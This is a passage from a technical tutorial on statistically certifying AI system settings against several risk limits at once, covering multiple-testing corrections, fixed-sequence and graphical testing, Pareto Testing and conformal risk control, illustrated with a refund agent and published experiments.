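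The rewriting is convenient, but the resulting test has less power when the group is small. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 runs are in French and none of them is unsafe. A test that counts only the French runs has a p-value of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006. In the rewritten form, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, barely below the limit, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is about 0.7. The shop should use the direct count for a group limit.

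### What may be chosen after seeing the data

As with a single risk, the user may choose any certified setting after seeing the results. The shop could switch to another next month if the distribution of runs hasn't changed.

The shop may also mix the certified settings by drawing one at random for each request, with fixed probabilities. Each risk of the mixture is a weighted average of that risk under the individual settings, so it is also at most α. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest mixing as a way to reach intermediate trade-offs on objectives with no set limit.

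The choice among certified settings must not depend on the request, however. Suppose half the requests are in English and half in French. One certified setting leads to unsafe actions in 8% of French requests and no English ones, and another does the reverse, so both have an overall rate of 4%. If the shop uses the first for French and the second for English, the overall rate is 8%. To use such a rule, the shop would have to include it in the grid as a separate setting.

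The shop must set the losses, the grid, δ and the limits before it looks at the calibration data. The limits are often the hardest to set, because a user may not know which combinations can be met. A manager who learns that A just exceeds the failure limit may be tempted to raise the limit.

Even with a single setting, choosing limits this way weakens the joint guarantee. Suppose the shop sets each of two limits to the lowest value that passes at the 10% level. Each limit is then a 90% upper confidence bound, so it lies above the true risk in at least 90% of calibration draws. If the losses are independent, the chance that both bounds hold can be as low as 81%. The joint guarantee now depends on the number of risks because the shop no longer tests one joint hypothesis with limits fixed in advance.

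When the grid is finite, a simple fix is to compute an upper bound for each setting and risk at error level δ/(Nm), which is 0.1/6 in the shop's example. All six bounds then hold at once with probability at least 90%. The bounds, rounded up to the next tenth of a percentage point, are as follows.

| Setting | Upper bound on unsafe actions | Upper bound on task failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4% | 21.8% |
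| B | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| C | 7.9% | 14.4% |

The shop can now study the table and choose a trade-off. If it picks A, it can announce limits of 4.4% and 21.8%, and the guarantee holds for that choice too.

### Limits traded off along a continuous threshold

Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, measured how often a risk bound fails when a user chooses a threshold from the data but computes the bound as if the threshold had been fixed in advance. Their classifier labelled the objects in MS COCO photographs. Lowering the threshold for including a label reduced the share of real objects missed but added false labels. They chose the threshold that minimized the sum of the two measured error rates, then computed an upper bound on the missed share. With δ = 0.1, the true missed share exceeded this bound in 14% of simulated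 calibration draws, rather than the allowed 10%, with either 300 or 500 images.

When a user chooses the risk limit from the data, the point at which a monotone risk crosses that limit also depends on the data. The bound must therefore hold at every point the user might select, not just one. The excess of four percentage points came from one simple rule for choosing the threshold. A user who tries several rules and keeps the best-looking result could exceed the limit by more.

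The remedy of Nguyen and colleagues is a bound that covers every threshold at once. For a monotone loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(λ) ≤ R̂(λ) + √( ln(e/δ) / (2n) ) for all λ simultaneously,

where R̂(λ) is the average calibration loss at λ. This holds at any sample size. With 500 runs and δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.057, compared with 0.048 from the simple Hoeffding bound for one threshold fixed in advance. Using Bonferroni with that Hoeffding bound would put N in place of e, so the new margin is smaller as soon as there are three thresholds. Monotonicity is what makes it so cheap: when the risk can only fall along the scale, bounds at a few points also constrain the values in between.

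Like other margins of fixed width, this one gives a loose bound when failures are rare. With 1,000 runs the margin is 0.041, so the 34 unsafe runs of setting B would give an upper bound of 7.5%, compared with 4.9% from the exact binomial method. For two monotone risks, the shop would also have to split δ between them.

Nguyen and colleagues used resampling to obtain narrower margins. They repeatedly drew n examples with replacement from the calibration data and recorded the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the original average loss and the average in the new sample. They used the 90th percentile of these gaps as the margin. A refined version covers only the thresholds whose measured risk is below a chosen level, such as 0.1, and allocates a small part of δ to the uncertainty about which thresholds those are. With 500 images, this version's reported bound exceeded the true risk by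 about 0.01 more on average than the invalid method's bound did.

In the experiments, the resampling methods stayed close to their stated error rates at moderate sample sizes, but their guarantee is asymptotic. A user who needs a finite-sample guarantee has to accept the wider margin or use a finite grid with exact bounds.

This approach can also bound some risks that aren't monotone. The error rate among requests that the agent handles itself is the share of all requests that it handles wrongly divided by the share that it handles. Both shares are monotone in the threshold, so the shop can bound the error rate by dividing an upper bound on the first by a lower bound on the second. For other losses, Nguyen and colleagues replace the loss with its running maximum along the threshold scale. The resulting bound is valid but can be loose if the original loss rises and falls a lot.

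### Two experiments with joint limits

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the joint procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their system computes an outlier score and rejects the image if the score reaches a threshold λ₁. Otherwise it returns a set of possible labels, whose size depends on a second threshold λ₂. They set limits of 0.05 on the share of ordinary images rejected and 0.01 on the share of accepted images whose label set omits the true class.

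The experiment used 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for validation, and searched about a million pairs of thresholds with a method designed for the two-dimensional grid. Over 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.1, the risks exceeded their limits about 10% of the time. This is the full rate that δ allows, so handling two risks together did not make the procedure overly cautious. The 10% is approximate, because a rate of 1% measured on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

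The calibrated system also rejected more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken images from ImageNet, another image collection. The certificate doesn't cover that result because its limits concern only ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A different kind of outlier could go undetected much more often.

The other experiment had three limits. An object detector had to find the objects in MS COCO photographs, outline each one and name its class. Each photograph received three losses:

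- **Recall loss:** the share of real objects that the detector missed or put in the wrong class.
- **Overlap loss:** one minus the average overlap between predicted and true outlines. The overlap is the number of pixels in both outlines divided by the number in either.
- **Coverage loss:** the share of detections whose set of possible classes omitted the true one.

A spurious detection counted as a complete failure in the overlap and coverage losses. Three thresholds controlled the number of detections, the size of the outlines and the size of the class sets, but changing any one could affect all three losses.

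The limits on recall and overlap loss were both 0.5. The third limit is 0.25 in the paper's captions and 0.75 in its text. Since the loss is one minus the coverage, 0.75 is probably the required coverage. The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 combinations. Each split used 3,000 photographs for calibration and 2,000 for validation.

With Bonferroni over the whole grid, a setting needs a measured loss of at most about 0.46 to pass a limit of 0.5. A single setting fixed in advance would need at most about 0.48. Correcting for the three risks too would lower the grid's cut-off by only another 0.002.

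Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the procedure kept all three risks within their limits in all 1,000 random splits. They chose among the certified settings by first making the class sets as small as possible, which raised coverage loss nearly to its limit, and only then improving detection and outlines. Recall and overlap loss therefore stayed well below their limits. A user who cared more about finding extra objects could have chosen a different certified setting from the same calibration data, with the same guarantee.

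## How can many settings be searched without losing the power to certify any?

An agent often has several adjustable numbers. Besides its confidence threshold, the refund agent might have a cap on tool calls and a refund amount above which staff must approve the payment. Twenty values for each make 20³ = 8,000 settings, so with δ = 0.1 the Bonferroni correction tests each one at level 0.1/8,000, or 0.0000125. On 1,000 runs, a single setting fixed in advance can pass the 5% limit on unsafe actions with up to 40 unsafe runs, but if it is one of 8,000 settings tested, it can have at most 23. A setting with a true unsafe-action rate of 3% would pass the single test 97% of the time and the corrected test only 11% of the time.

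Most of the 8,000 settings are not worth testing because they are clearly unsafe, too expensive or worse than a neighbour in every respect. A user who can guess which settings are promising without looking at the calibration runs can concentrate the error level on those.

### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed sequence testing does this with an ordered list.

1. Without looking at the calibration data, the user puts the settings in order, usually with those most likely to pass first.
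2. The user tests the first setting at the full level δ and certifies it if its p-value is at most δ.
3. If it passes, the user tests the next setting, again at the full level δ, and continues down the list.
4. At the first failure, testing stops. No later setting gets a certificate, however small its p-value.

This procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ. Let λ* be the first setting in the order that breaks a limit. It depends on the order and the true risks but not on the calibration draw. No setting before λ* can be falsely certified, and testing continues past λ* only if λ* passes, so any false certificate requires λ* to pass. This happens with probability at most δ because the null hypothesis for λ* is true. The argument holds for any number of settings and any dependence between their p-values. For several risks, p is still the largest of the p-values for the separate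 limits.

The family-wise error rate is at most the probability that λ* has a p-value of at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the two are equal, but an error also requires every earlier setting to pass. They are close when the earlier settings are very likely to pass, and the method then uses almost all of the error level, whereas Bonferroni typically leaves much of it unused.

The testing order must not be chosen using the runs that provide the p-values. Suppose the shop has 20 versions of its agent, each with a true unsafe-action rate just above 5% and its own batch of 200 runs. If it sorts them by p-value and tests the smallest at level 0.1, it wrongly certifies a version about 72% of the time. The proof fails because the calibration runs now determine which bad setting is tested first.

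In the MS COCO test with a 50% limit on false labels, fixed sequence testing gave the median image 6 labels, compared with 5 under Bonferroni. At the 99.9th percentile, the counts were 26 and 24. The gain was small, probably because Bonferroni loses little power with thousands of calibration images.

### Where to start when risks conflict

Testing settings from the most cautious to the least is natural for a single risk but can fail immediately when there are several. For example, the refund agent's most cautious setting hands every request to staff, which exceeds the cost limit. A sequence that starts there will almost certainly stop at its first test, even if thresholds around 0.8 satisfy all three limits.

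As one remedy, the shop could run a separate sequence from each of 20 evenly spaced starting points on its list, testing at δ/20 instead of δ. A false certificate requires the first bad setting in some sequence to pass. There are at most 20 such settings, and each passes with probability at most δ/20, so the probability of any false certificate is still at most δ. At level δ/20, a setting can pass with up to 32 unsafe runs in 1,000, and one with a true unsafe rate of 3% passes 69% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend this version when neighbouring settings behave alike but the user doesn't know where the best ones are.

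### Passing error budget through a graph

Sequential graphical testing is more general. Bretz, Maurer and colleagues developed it in 2009 for clinical trials, which usually have only a few hypotheses. Each setting i starts with an error budget δᵢ, and the budgets add up to δ. If setting i passes, the weight g_ij on the arrow from i to j is the share of i's budget that goes to j. The weights on the arrows leaving a setting add up to at most 1.

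When setting i passes, the user removes it from the graph and updates what remains:

δ_j becomes δ_j + δᵢ g_ij,

g_kj becomes (g_kj + g_ki g_ij) / (1 − g_ki g_ik).

The second line reconnects the arrows that used to run through i.

Suppose the shop tests thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and expects 0.80 to be the best compromise. It gives 0.80 a budget of 0.06 and each of the others 0.02. If 0.80 passes, half its budget goes to each neighbour. If a neighbour passes, its whole budget goes to 0.80. The p-values are 0.08 for 0.70, 0.05 for 0.80 and 0.045 for 0.90.

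| Stage | Budget at 0.70 | Budget at 0.80 | Budget at 0.90 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.80 passes, since 0.05 ≤ 0.06 |
| After 0.80 passes | 0.05 | removed | 0.05 | 0.90 passes, since 0.045 ≤ 0.05 |
| After 0.90 passes | 0.10 | removed | removed | 0.70 passes, since 0.08 ≤ 0.10 |

Once 0.80 is removed, the weight from 0.90 to 0.70 becomes (0 + 1 × 0.5)/(1 − 1 × 0.5) = 1, so 0.70 receives threshold 0.90's entire budget. All three thresholds pass. Bonferroni and Holm would certify none, because no p-value is below 0.1/3.

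A fixed sequence starting at 0.80 would also certify all three, but the graph can continue after some failures that would stop the sequence. If 0.90 had a p-value of 0.3 and 0.70 had one of 0.04, a sequence in the order 0.80, 0.90, 0.70 would stop before reaching 0.70. The graph would still certify 0.70, at its budget of 0.05. In exchange, the graph tests 0.80 at 0.06 rather than 0.1, so a p-value of 0.07 there would leave all three uncertified.

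The guarantee holds because moving budgets between settings never increases their total. Until the first false certificate, only good settings have passed, so a bad setting's budget is no larger than it would be if every good setting had passed. These maximum budgets for the bad settings are fixed numbers that add up to at most δ, so the chance that any bad setting passes is at most δ.

For the million pairs of thresholds in their CIFAR-10 experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues designed such graphs by hand. One divided the budget equally among the values of the outlier threshold. For each value, it tested the largest label sets first, then smaller ones, and passed any leftover budget to the next value. Another started with the whole budget at the safest corner of the grid and spread it outwards. On a grid with N values per side, this gives each setting on the main diagonal at most δ/(N −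 1). With 1,001 values per side, that is 0.0001, a thousand times Bonferroni's cut-off, provided that the settings on the way there pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that other approaches had more power in this experiment.

### Learning the order from part of the data

When a system has three interacting thresholds, the user may not know in advance a good order for testing the settings. The user can split the calibration runs into two parts, choose an order using the first, and test in that order on the second. Given the first part, the order is fixed and the remaining runs are still independent draws from the same distribution, so the proof for a fixed order applies whatever the first part contains.

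Angelopoulos and colleagues used this idea for object detection. Using the first part of the data, they picked settings whose p-values for all the risks were nearly equal, and ordered them from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Such a path leads to settings that come close to all the limits at about the same time. It ignores any objective without a limit, such as the amount of computation when the user just wants it as low as possible.

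Pareto Testing, the method of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, tests only settings on the Pareto front. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If one version of the refund agent costs $4 a request with 2% unsafe runs and another costs $5 with 3%, the second is off the front. Testing it could end the testing early and could never lead to a better choice.

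The method has four steps:

1. On the first part of the data, estimate all the risks and unrestricted objectives, and find the Pareto front.
2. Still on the first part, compute each front setting's largest p-value and sort the settings from low to high.
3. On the second part, compute new p-values and run fixed sequence testing in that order at level δ.
4. Among the certified settings, choose the one with the best unrestricted objective.

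When there are several risk limits, the user can shorten the list further by comparing each setting's largest p-value across those limits. If two settings differ only in how they trade one risk against another, the user can drop the one with the larger value before testing, provided it does no better on the objective.

Splitting the data reduces power, but much less than correcting for thousands of settings does. The table shows the shop's chances of certifying that a setting with a true rate of 3% meets the unsafe-action limit.

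| Procedure | Runs used for testing | Most unsafe runs allowed | Chance of passing this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order known in advance | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 97% |
| Order learned on half the runs | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 82% |
| Bonferroni over 10 settings | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) | 80% |
| Bonferroni over 8,000 settings | 1,000 | 23 (2.3%) | 11% |

With ten settings, learning a testing order on half the runs works about as well as using Bonferroni on all of them. With 8,000 settings, it works far better than Bonferroni, provided the learned order is good. For both ordered methods, the chances of certifying a setting assume that testing reaches that setting, which requires every earlier setting to pass.

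### The Transformer experiments

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on BERT-base, the model from their experiment with two limits. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another. Three thresholds controlled which heads to remove, which words to drop from the input, and when to stop before the last layer. They took 18, 20 and 18 values respectively, which gave 6,480 combinations.

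The five tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), sorting news by topic (AG News), matching questions with answers (QNLI), recognizing equivalent questions (QQP), and MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the earlier experiment. The full model's accuracy ranged from 86% to 94%. Calibration sets had 3,400 examples for QNLI, 10,000 for MNLI and 5,000 for the other tasks.

The main experiment minimized computation while limiting the accuracy lost by skipping it, with limits from 0.025 to 0.2 and δ = 0.1. An example counted as a loss of 1 if the full model got it right and the reduced model got it wrong. The reverse case counted as 0 rather than as a gain, so the limit was slightly stricter than one on the net drop in accuracy.

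Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues repeated each experiment on 50 to 100 random splits. Among the methods with a guarantee, Pareto Testing chose the settings that needed the least computation on every task and at every limit. Sorting the settings by p-value alone led to choices that needed more computation, because many settings had similar accuracy but different computational demands. A three-dimensional graph did well compared with the other methods when the limit was strict, but often less well as the limit rose. They suggest that its budget was spread inefficiently over the larger acceptable region. On QNLI, they also tried choosing the setting that needed the least computation among those that met the limit on the calibration data, with and without a p-value test but with no correction for multiple settings. Both versions exceeded the limit more often than the 10% that δ allows.

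BERT-base is tiny by current standards, so the computing savings are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between search methods has more lasting value because they all used the same grid and model.

### Searching only where a setting can pass

Evaluating 6,480 settings is feasible when each one only changes thresholds on a trained model. If each setting requires training a new model, even 100 may be too many. On AG News, replacing the grid with an automatic optimizer gave reasonable results with 50 evaluations, though the full grid remained better at some limits.

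*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) argues that finding the whole Pareto front wastes evaluations, because settings with losses far below the limit are safe but inefficient, and those with losses above it will fail the test. The search should aim for the highest measured loss that can still pass, α_max. With the simple Hoeffding p-value, α_max is the limit α minus the safety margin given earlier. For α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and 5,000 test examples, α_max is about 3.5%.

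The search uses a separate validation set of k examples, so its measurements are noisy too. The method therefore searches within a margin of √(ln(1/δ′)/(2k)) on each side of α_max. With k = 5,000 and δ′ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, the margin is 3 percentage points and the interval runs from about 0.5% to 6.5%, which excludes little. The experiments used the tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to narrow it. The choice of δ′ affects only the efficiency of the search, because the final test uses different data.

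Bayesian optimization then chooses which settings to try by fitting a statistical model to the settings evaluated so far and predicting the losses of the rest. At each step, it evaluates the setting that should most improve the known Pareto front within the target region. When the budget runs out, the user keeps the settings on the front, sorts them by p-value on the validation set and runs fixed sequence testing on the calibration set.

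The experiments covered four trade-offs: prediction error against unequal treatment of men and women in income prediction, average error against the worst group's error in recognizing hair colour, reconstruction quality against the realism of generated digits, and accuracy against computation in BERT. Every method used the same final test, so only the search differed. On average over 50 random splits, the guided search did best in almost all cases. In one comparison, it did as well with 50 evaluations as a uniform grid of more than 6,000 settings.

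A user can also look at the early search results before choosing the risk limits, to avoid limits that no setting can meet. The guarantee still holds because the choice does not use the calibration data.

### A fixed order on a two-dimensional grid

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows what a simple order can achieve without any learning. It checks a language model's summaries of medical documents. Another model estimates how important each sentence in the original document is and how likely the summary is to have left it out. CARE shows a sentence to a clinician if both scores reach their thresholds. The loss is the share of truly important omissions that CARE fails to show.

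The two thresholds each take 21 values from 0 to 1, which gives 441 settings. CARE tests them in order of the sum of the thresholds, starting from (0, 0), which shows every sentence and so has no loss. With a 15% limit and δ = 0.05, it can certify a setting from as few as 19 documents if none has any loss. A Bonferroni correction over all 441 settings would need at least 56. Among the certified settings, CARE picks the one that shows the fewest sentences.

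Setting the thresholds one at a time doesn't work. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated omission threshold, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50% on the five collections of documents. With joint calibration, the average loss was between 2% and 10.4%. The loss on test documents then exceeded 15% only on ACI-Bench, the smallest collection, in 4 of 100 random splits.

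The researchers also learned the order on a third of the calibration data. They compared both versions with an optimizer that picks the best-looking setting on the whole grid but has no valid guarantee. The table shows the average number of source sentences a clinician would have to review per document.

| Documents | CARE's fixed order | Order learned on a third of the data | Optimizer without a guarantee |
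|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations (ACI-Bench) | 15.2 | 31.0 | 9.6 |
| Hospital stays (MIMIC-BHC) | 71.4 | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Private discharge records (Priv-DS) | 235.8 | 230.0 | 219.0 |
| Biomedical articles (SumPubMed) | 122.4 | 124.5 | 112.1 |

The fixed order required 1.08 to 2.51 times as much review as the optimizer. Part of the difference arises because the high-probability guarantee requires a margin below the limit. The rest arises because the search ends at the first failure. Settings with the same sum can behave very differently, so a better setting may come right after the one that failed.

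Learning the order helped on two collections and hurt on three. It doubled the workload on ACI-Bench, where it left only about 57 of the 86 calibration documents for testing. But it also hurt on MIMIC-BHC, which had 350 calibration documents, so a larger calibration set doesn't ensure that learning the order helps.

Calibrating a single threshold on the product of the two scores is sometimes better than searching a grid. On X-ray reports, this method showed clinicians 19% of the source sentences, compared with 26% for CARE. It was marginally better on biomedical articles and worse on the other three collections.

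### Reusing the calibration runs

Developers usually tune an agent more than once: they test it, see it fail, change the prompt or the thresholds, and test again. The guarantee from fixed sequence testing doesn't cover this, because the method allows further tests only after a success. Reordering the settings after an early stop and retesting them on the same runs also breaks the guarantee, as does repeatedly splitting the data until some setting passes.

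A developer can run several rounds of testing by dividing δ among them in advance. Suppose the shop plans up to ten rounds on the same 1,000 runs, tests one new version in each at δ/10 and stops at the first pass. If the shop learns nothing from a failed round except that the version failed, the guarantee holds even though each version is a response to earlier failures. The feedback before the first pass is always the same, so the calibration data can't influence which version comes next. The ten versions the shop might test are therefore fixed with respect to the calibration draw, and Bonferroni applies.

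The protection disappears if the developer reads the failed runs. A prompt rewritten to fix the 45 unsafe runs in the calibration set may do well on those runs and no better on new ones, so its p-value on that set is no longer valid. The shop needs separate development runs for diagnosing failures and fresh calibration runs for any version it has tuned on the old ones. Fresh runs make each new p-value valid, but the shop must still divide δ among the rounds to limit the chance of any false certificate. Methods based on e-processes, running measures of evidence that remain valid whenever testing stops, allow more flexible choices as new runs arrive.

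## When is it enough to control several risks on average?

A user who accepts a limit that holds on average does not need an error level δ. If the loss is also monotone, meaning it never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, the user can search any number of thresholds without a correction. Conformal risk control (CRC) does this with a single inequality.

### The rule and its proof

For a monotone loss between 0 and 1, CRC picks the least cautious threshold λ that satisfies

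( ℓ₁(λ) + ℓ₂(λ) + … + ℓ_n(λ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where ℓ_i(λ) is the loss of calibration run i. The extra 1 stands for the next run, whose loss is unknown but can't exceed 1. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, CRC returns the most cautious one, which must have a loss of at most α on every run.

The refund agent's unsafe-action loss is monotone. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the sum in the brackets can be at most 10. CRC therefore picks the lowest threshold with at most 9 unsafe runs.

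In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee by comparing CRC with an imaginary rule that also sees the next run.

1. The imaginary rule picks λ*, the least cautious threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs is at most α. The order of the runs makes no difference to λ*.
2. Under exchangeability, the next run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore their average, which is at most α.
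3. CRC gives the next run the worst possible loss, so any threshold that passes CRC's inequality also passes the imaginary rule's. CRC's choice λ̂ is then at least as cautious as λ*. Because the loss is monotone, the next run's loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ*.

CRC also keeps the expected loss close to the limit α. If the runs are independent and a run's loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). For losses of 0 or 1, this lower bound rises to α − 1/(n + 1), so the expected unsafe-action rate in the example is between 4.5% and 5%.

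### What the smaller sample gives up

With no failures, CRC's inequality becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. For a 5% limit, 19 failure-free runs are enough, compared with 45 for the high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.1. CRC needs fewer runs because it doesn't limit how often the chosen threshold's risk exceeds the limit.

If the agent's true unsafe rate falls continuously as the threshold rises, the binomial formula gives the chance that CRC picks a threshold whose true rate is above a given r. Let λ_r be the threshold at which the true rate is r. CRC picks a threshold below λ_r, where the rate is above r, when λ_r itself satisfies the inequality. With 199 runs, this happens when at most 9 of them are unsafe at λ_r.

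| Calibration runs | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance of a much higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38% | 14% (above 10%) |
| 199 | 46% | 10% (above 7%) |

More runs make an overshoot smaller here, but not less likely. The experiments in *Conformal Risk Control* show the same pattern. With 4,000 calibration photographs from MS COCO and a limit of 0.1 on the share of objects missed, the measured risk had a mean of 0.0996 and a standard deviation of 0.0052 over 1,000 splits. With 30,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 0.05 on a different loss, the mean was 0.0499 and the standard deviation was 0.0011.

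### Several risks with one threshold

Suppose the shop also limits the share of runs in which the agent reveals a customer's private details. Raising the threshold reduces this risk too. The shop can run CRC separately for each risk and deploy the highest resulting threshold. If unsafe actions require 0.72 and privacy leaks require 0.80, it deploys 0.80. Each loss is then no higher than it would be at the threshold CRC chose for it, so every limit holds on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this works even for infinitely many risks, with no correction for their number.

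The method fails for the agent's cost, which usually rises with the threshold. If handing over a request never lowers its cost, the shop can compute a minimum threshold for safety and a maximum threshold for cost, and deploy nothing when the minimum exceeds the maximum. Both limits then hold on average if not deploying counts as zero loss. But the average loss over only the calibration sets that lead to deployment may exceed a limit.

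### Filters that affect one another

Some systems have several thresholds, and changing one affects the risks that the others control. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of filters in a fixed order. A language model drafts an answer, and each filter scores it. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines what happens, such as a refusal or a warning. If no score exceeds its threshold, the user gets the original answer.

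The loss for filter j is the penalty for its response if it fires first, and 0 otherwise. Raising its threshold makes it fire less often, which lowers its loss. But more answers then reach the later filters, whose losses can rise.

These limits cap the loss from intervening, but not the harm in answers that pass every filter. As a separate objective, the method tries to minimize the average loss from those answers while staying within the limits. Lower thresholds let fewer answers through, so the best choice is to make each filter fire as often as its limit allows.

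This structure lets the user set the thresholds one after another by dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and reuses earlier answers. A simple version, MultiRisk-Base, sets the first threshold so that its average calibration loss just meets the limit, then sets the second given the first, and so on. It has no finite-sample guarantee. In a simulation with 20 calibration points, one cost was usually between 0 and 1 but had a 1% chance of being 90. MultiRisk-Base's average risk was 0.67, above the limit of 0.23, because most calibration sets contained no cost of 90.

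MultiRisk adds CRC's allowance for the next run, but this alone isn't enough. The second filter's loss depends on the first threshold, which was calculated without the next run. The n + 1 runs therefore no longer play interchangeable parts. With two filters and costs between 0 and 1, the method deals with this as follows:

1. Set the first threshold, λ̂₁, by the CRC rule at limit α₁.
2. Compute a higher stand-in, λ̃₁, by the same rule at the stricter limit α₁ − 1/(n + 1).
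3. Set the second threshold, λ̂₂, by the CRC rule at limit α₂, as if the first threshold were λ̃₁.
4. Deploy λ̂₁ and λ̂₂.

The threshold that someone with all n + 1 runs would choose at the stricter limit lies between λ̂₁ and λ̃₁. That threshold does not depend on the order of the runs, so the exchangeability proof applies to it. Raising the first threshold never lowers the second loss, so calibrating for λ̃₁ also controls the second risk for the pair of thresholds that the user deploys. With more filters, the earlier ones need more stand-in thresholds.

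The paper's general formula lowers each limit by the difference between the largest and smallest costs, divided by n + 1. This reduction is too small when the smallest cost is above zero. A filter that doesn't fire has a loss of 0 whatever its response would have cost, so the proof requires a reduction of the largest cost divided by n + 1. Setting the smallest cost to 0 in the formula gives this reduction.

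The guarantee requires exchangeable runs, finite scores and known bounds on the costs. Each filter must also stay within its limit on every run when set to its highest threshold. This condition is easy to meet for a limit on costs, because a filter that never fires incurs no cost, but it would be much harder to meet for a limit on harm.

### How tight MultiRisk is

Joshi and colleagues also prove that each risk is at least α_j − A_j/(n + 1), where A_j is a constant that depends on the costs. The proof requires continuous scores, positive costs, and limits that are strict enough to matter but leave some slack at the highest thresholds. For three filters with costs between 0.5 and 1, the constants in the paper are 1.5, 5.5 and 17.5. With 500 calibration runs, the risks would lie within 0.003, 0.011 and 0.035 of their limits. Correcting the reduction described above widens the last gap to about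 0.05.

When the control is this tight, each risk often slightly exceeds its limit. If three risks each exceed their limits on 46% of calibration sets, independently, at least one exceeds its limit on 84% of the sets. An average guarantee does not bound this percentage, however many risks it covers.

The objective also approaches its best possible value as n grows, but perhaps very slowly. The bound on the gap is proportional to (log n / n) raised to the power 1/(2νᵐ), where m is the number of filters and ν ≥ 1 is larger when the scores are sparse in some regions. The power is 1/2 when ν = 1, but only 1/16 when ν = 2 and there are three filters. In that case, (log n / n)^(1/16) is still about 0.76 at n = 500, before multiplying by the unknown constant.

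### The PKU-SafeRLHF experiment

The main experiment in *MultiRisk* used questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer language models, and answers from a reproduction of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. It used 500 calibration points and 500 test points. Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, provided two of the three filter scores. One covered violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer.

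All three filters replaced the answer with the same refusal. The loss from filtering an answer was the unhelpfulness of this refusal, as measured by a reward model. The objective was the unhelpfulness of the answers that passed. The two harm constraints therefore limited how much the safety filters could reduce helpfulness, and the experiment didn't limit the rate of harmful answers reaching users.

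Joshi and colleagues varied one limit at a time from 10% to 50% of the largest cost and kept the other two at 10%. Over 10 random splits, MultiRisk and MultiRisk-Base behaved almost identically and kept the three risks close to their limits. Both achieved a lower objective than three versions of Learn-then-Test (LTT). However, Joshi and colleagues took the largest cost from the calibration data, but the proof requires a bound known in advance.

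The comparison with LTT is hard to interpret because the two methods give different guarantees. To make them comparable, the researchers replaced each LTT limit α_j with (α_j − δV)/(1 − δ), where V is the largest cost. This is roughly the limit at which a high-probability guarantee would also keep the average within α_j. At the strictest α_j, 10% of V, δ = 0.05 would lower LTT's limit to 5.3% of V, and δ = 0.1 would lower it to zero. Much of LTT's disadvantage may come from this conversion.

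The baseline also used a Bonferroni correction, which is strict on a three-dimensional grid, and p-values from the central limit theorem, which are valid only in the limit of infinite data. The researchers argue that Pareto Testing would be no different from LTT because every combination of thresholds lies on the Pareto front. But Pareto Testing also learns an order for testing the settings and tests each one at the full level δ, so it might have done much better than Bonferroni.

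### Why CRC fails without monotonicity

The last step of CRC's proof needs the loss at a more cautious threshold to be no higher. Without this, λ̂ can be more cautious than λ* and still have a higher loss. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out how bad the result can be in a simple case. Each of m settings fails independently with probability p on every run, and a final setting never fails. If q is the probability that one of the m settings passes CRC's inequality by luck, the expected loss is

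p × ( 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ ).

For instance, the shop might test unrelated versions of its agent, each with a true unsafe rate of 10%, on 199 runs. Each version has a probability of about 0.0038 of passing, which requires at most 9 unsafe runs. The expected unsafe rate is 3.1% with 100 versions, but it rises to 9.8%, nearly twice the limit, with 1,000, because at least one version almost always passes by luck. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with other failure rates the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the limit.

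Their simplest remedy is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone and never below the original, so CRC works again. This is useful when the original loss rises only a little as the threshold becomes more cautious. It would be useless for the refund agent's cost, because the most cautious setting sends every request to staff at a loss of 0.45. The replacement loss would therefore be at least 0.45 at every threshold, above the 0.30 limit.

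### Paying for the size of the grid

A grid with few settings offers few chances of a lucky pass. For m settings and independent runs with losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that CRC's expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n ln(2m)) ).

A user can therefore meet the original limit α on average by running CRC at the lower limit α − D. This requires the last setting on the grid to have an average loss of at most α − D, though its loss on individual runs may be higher.

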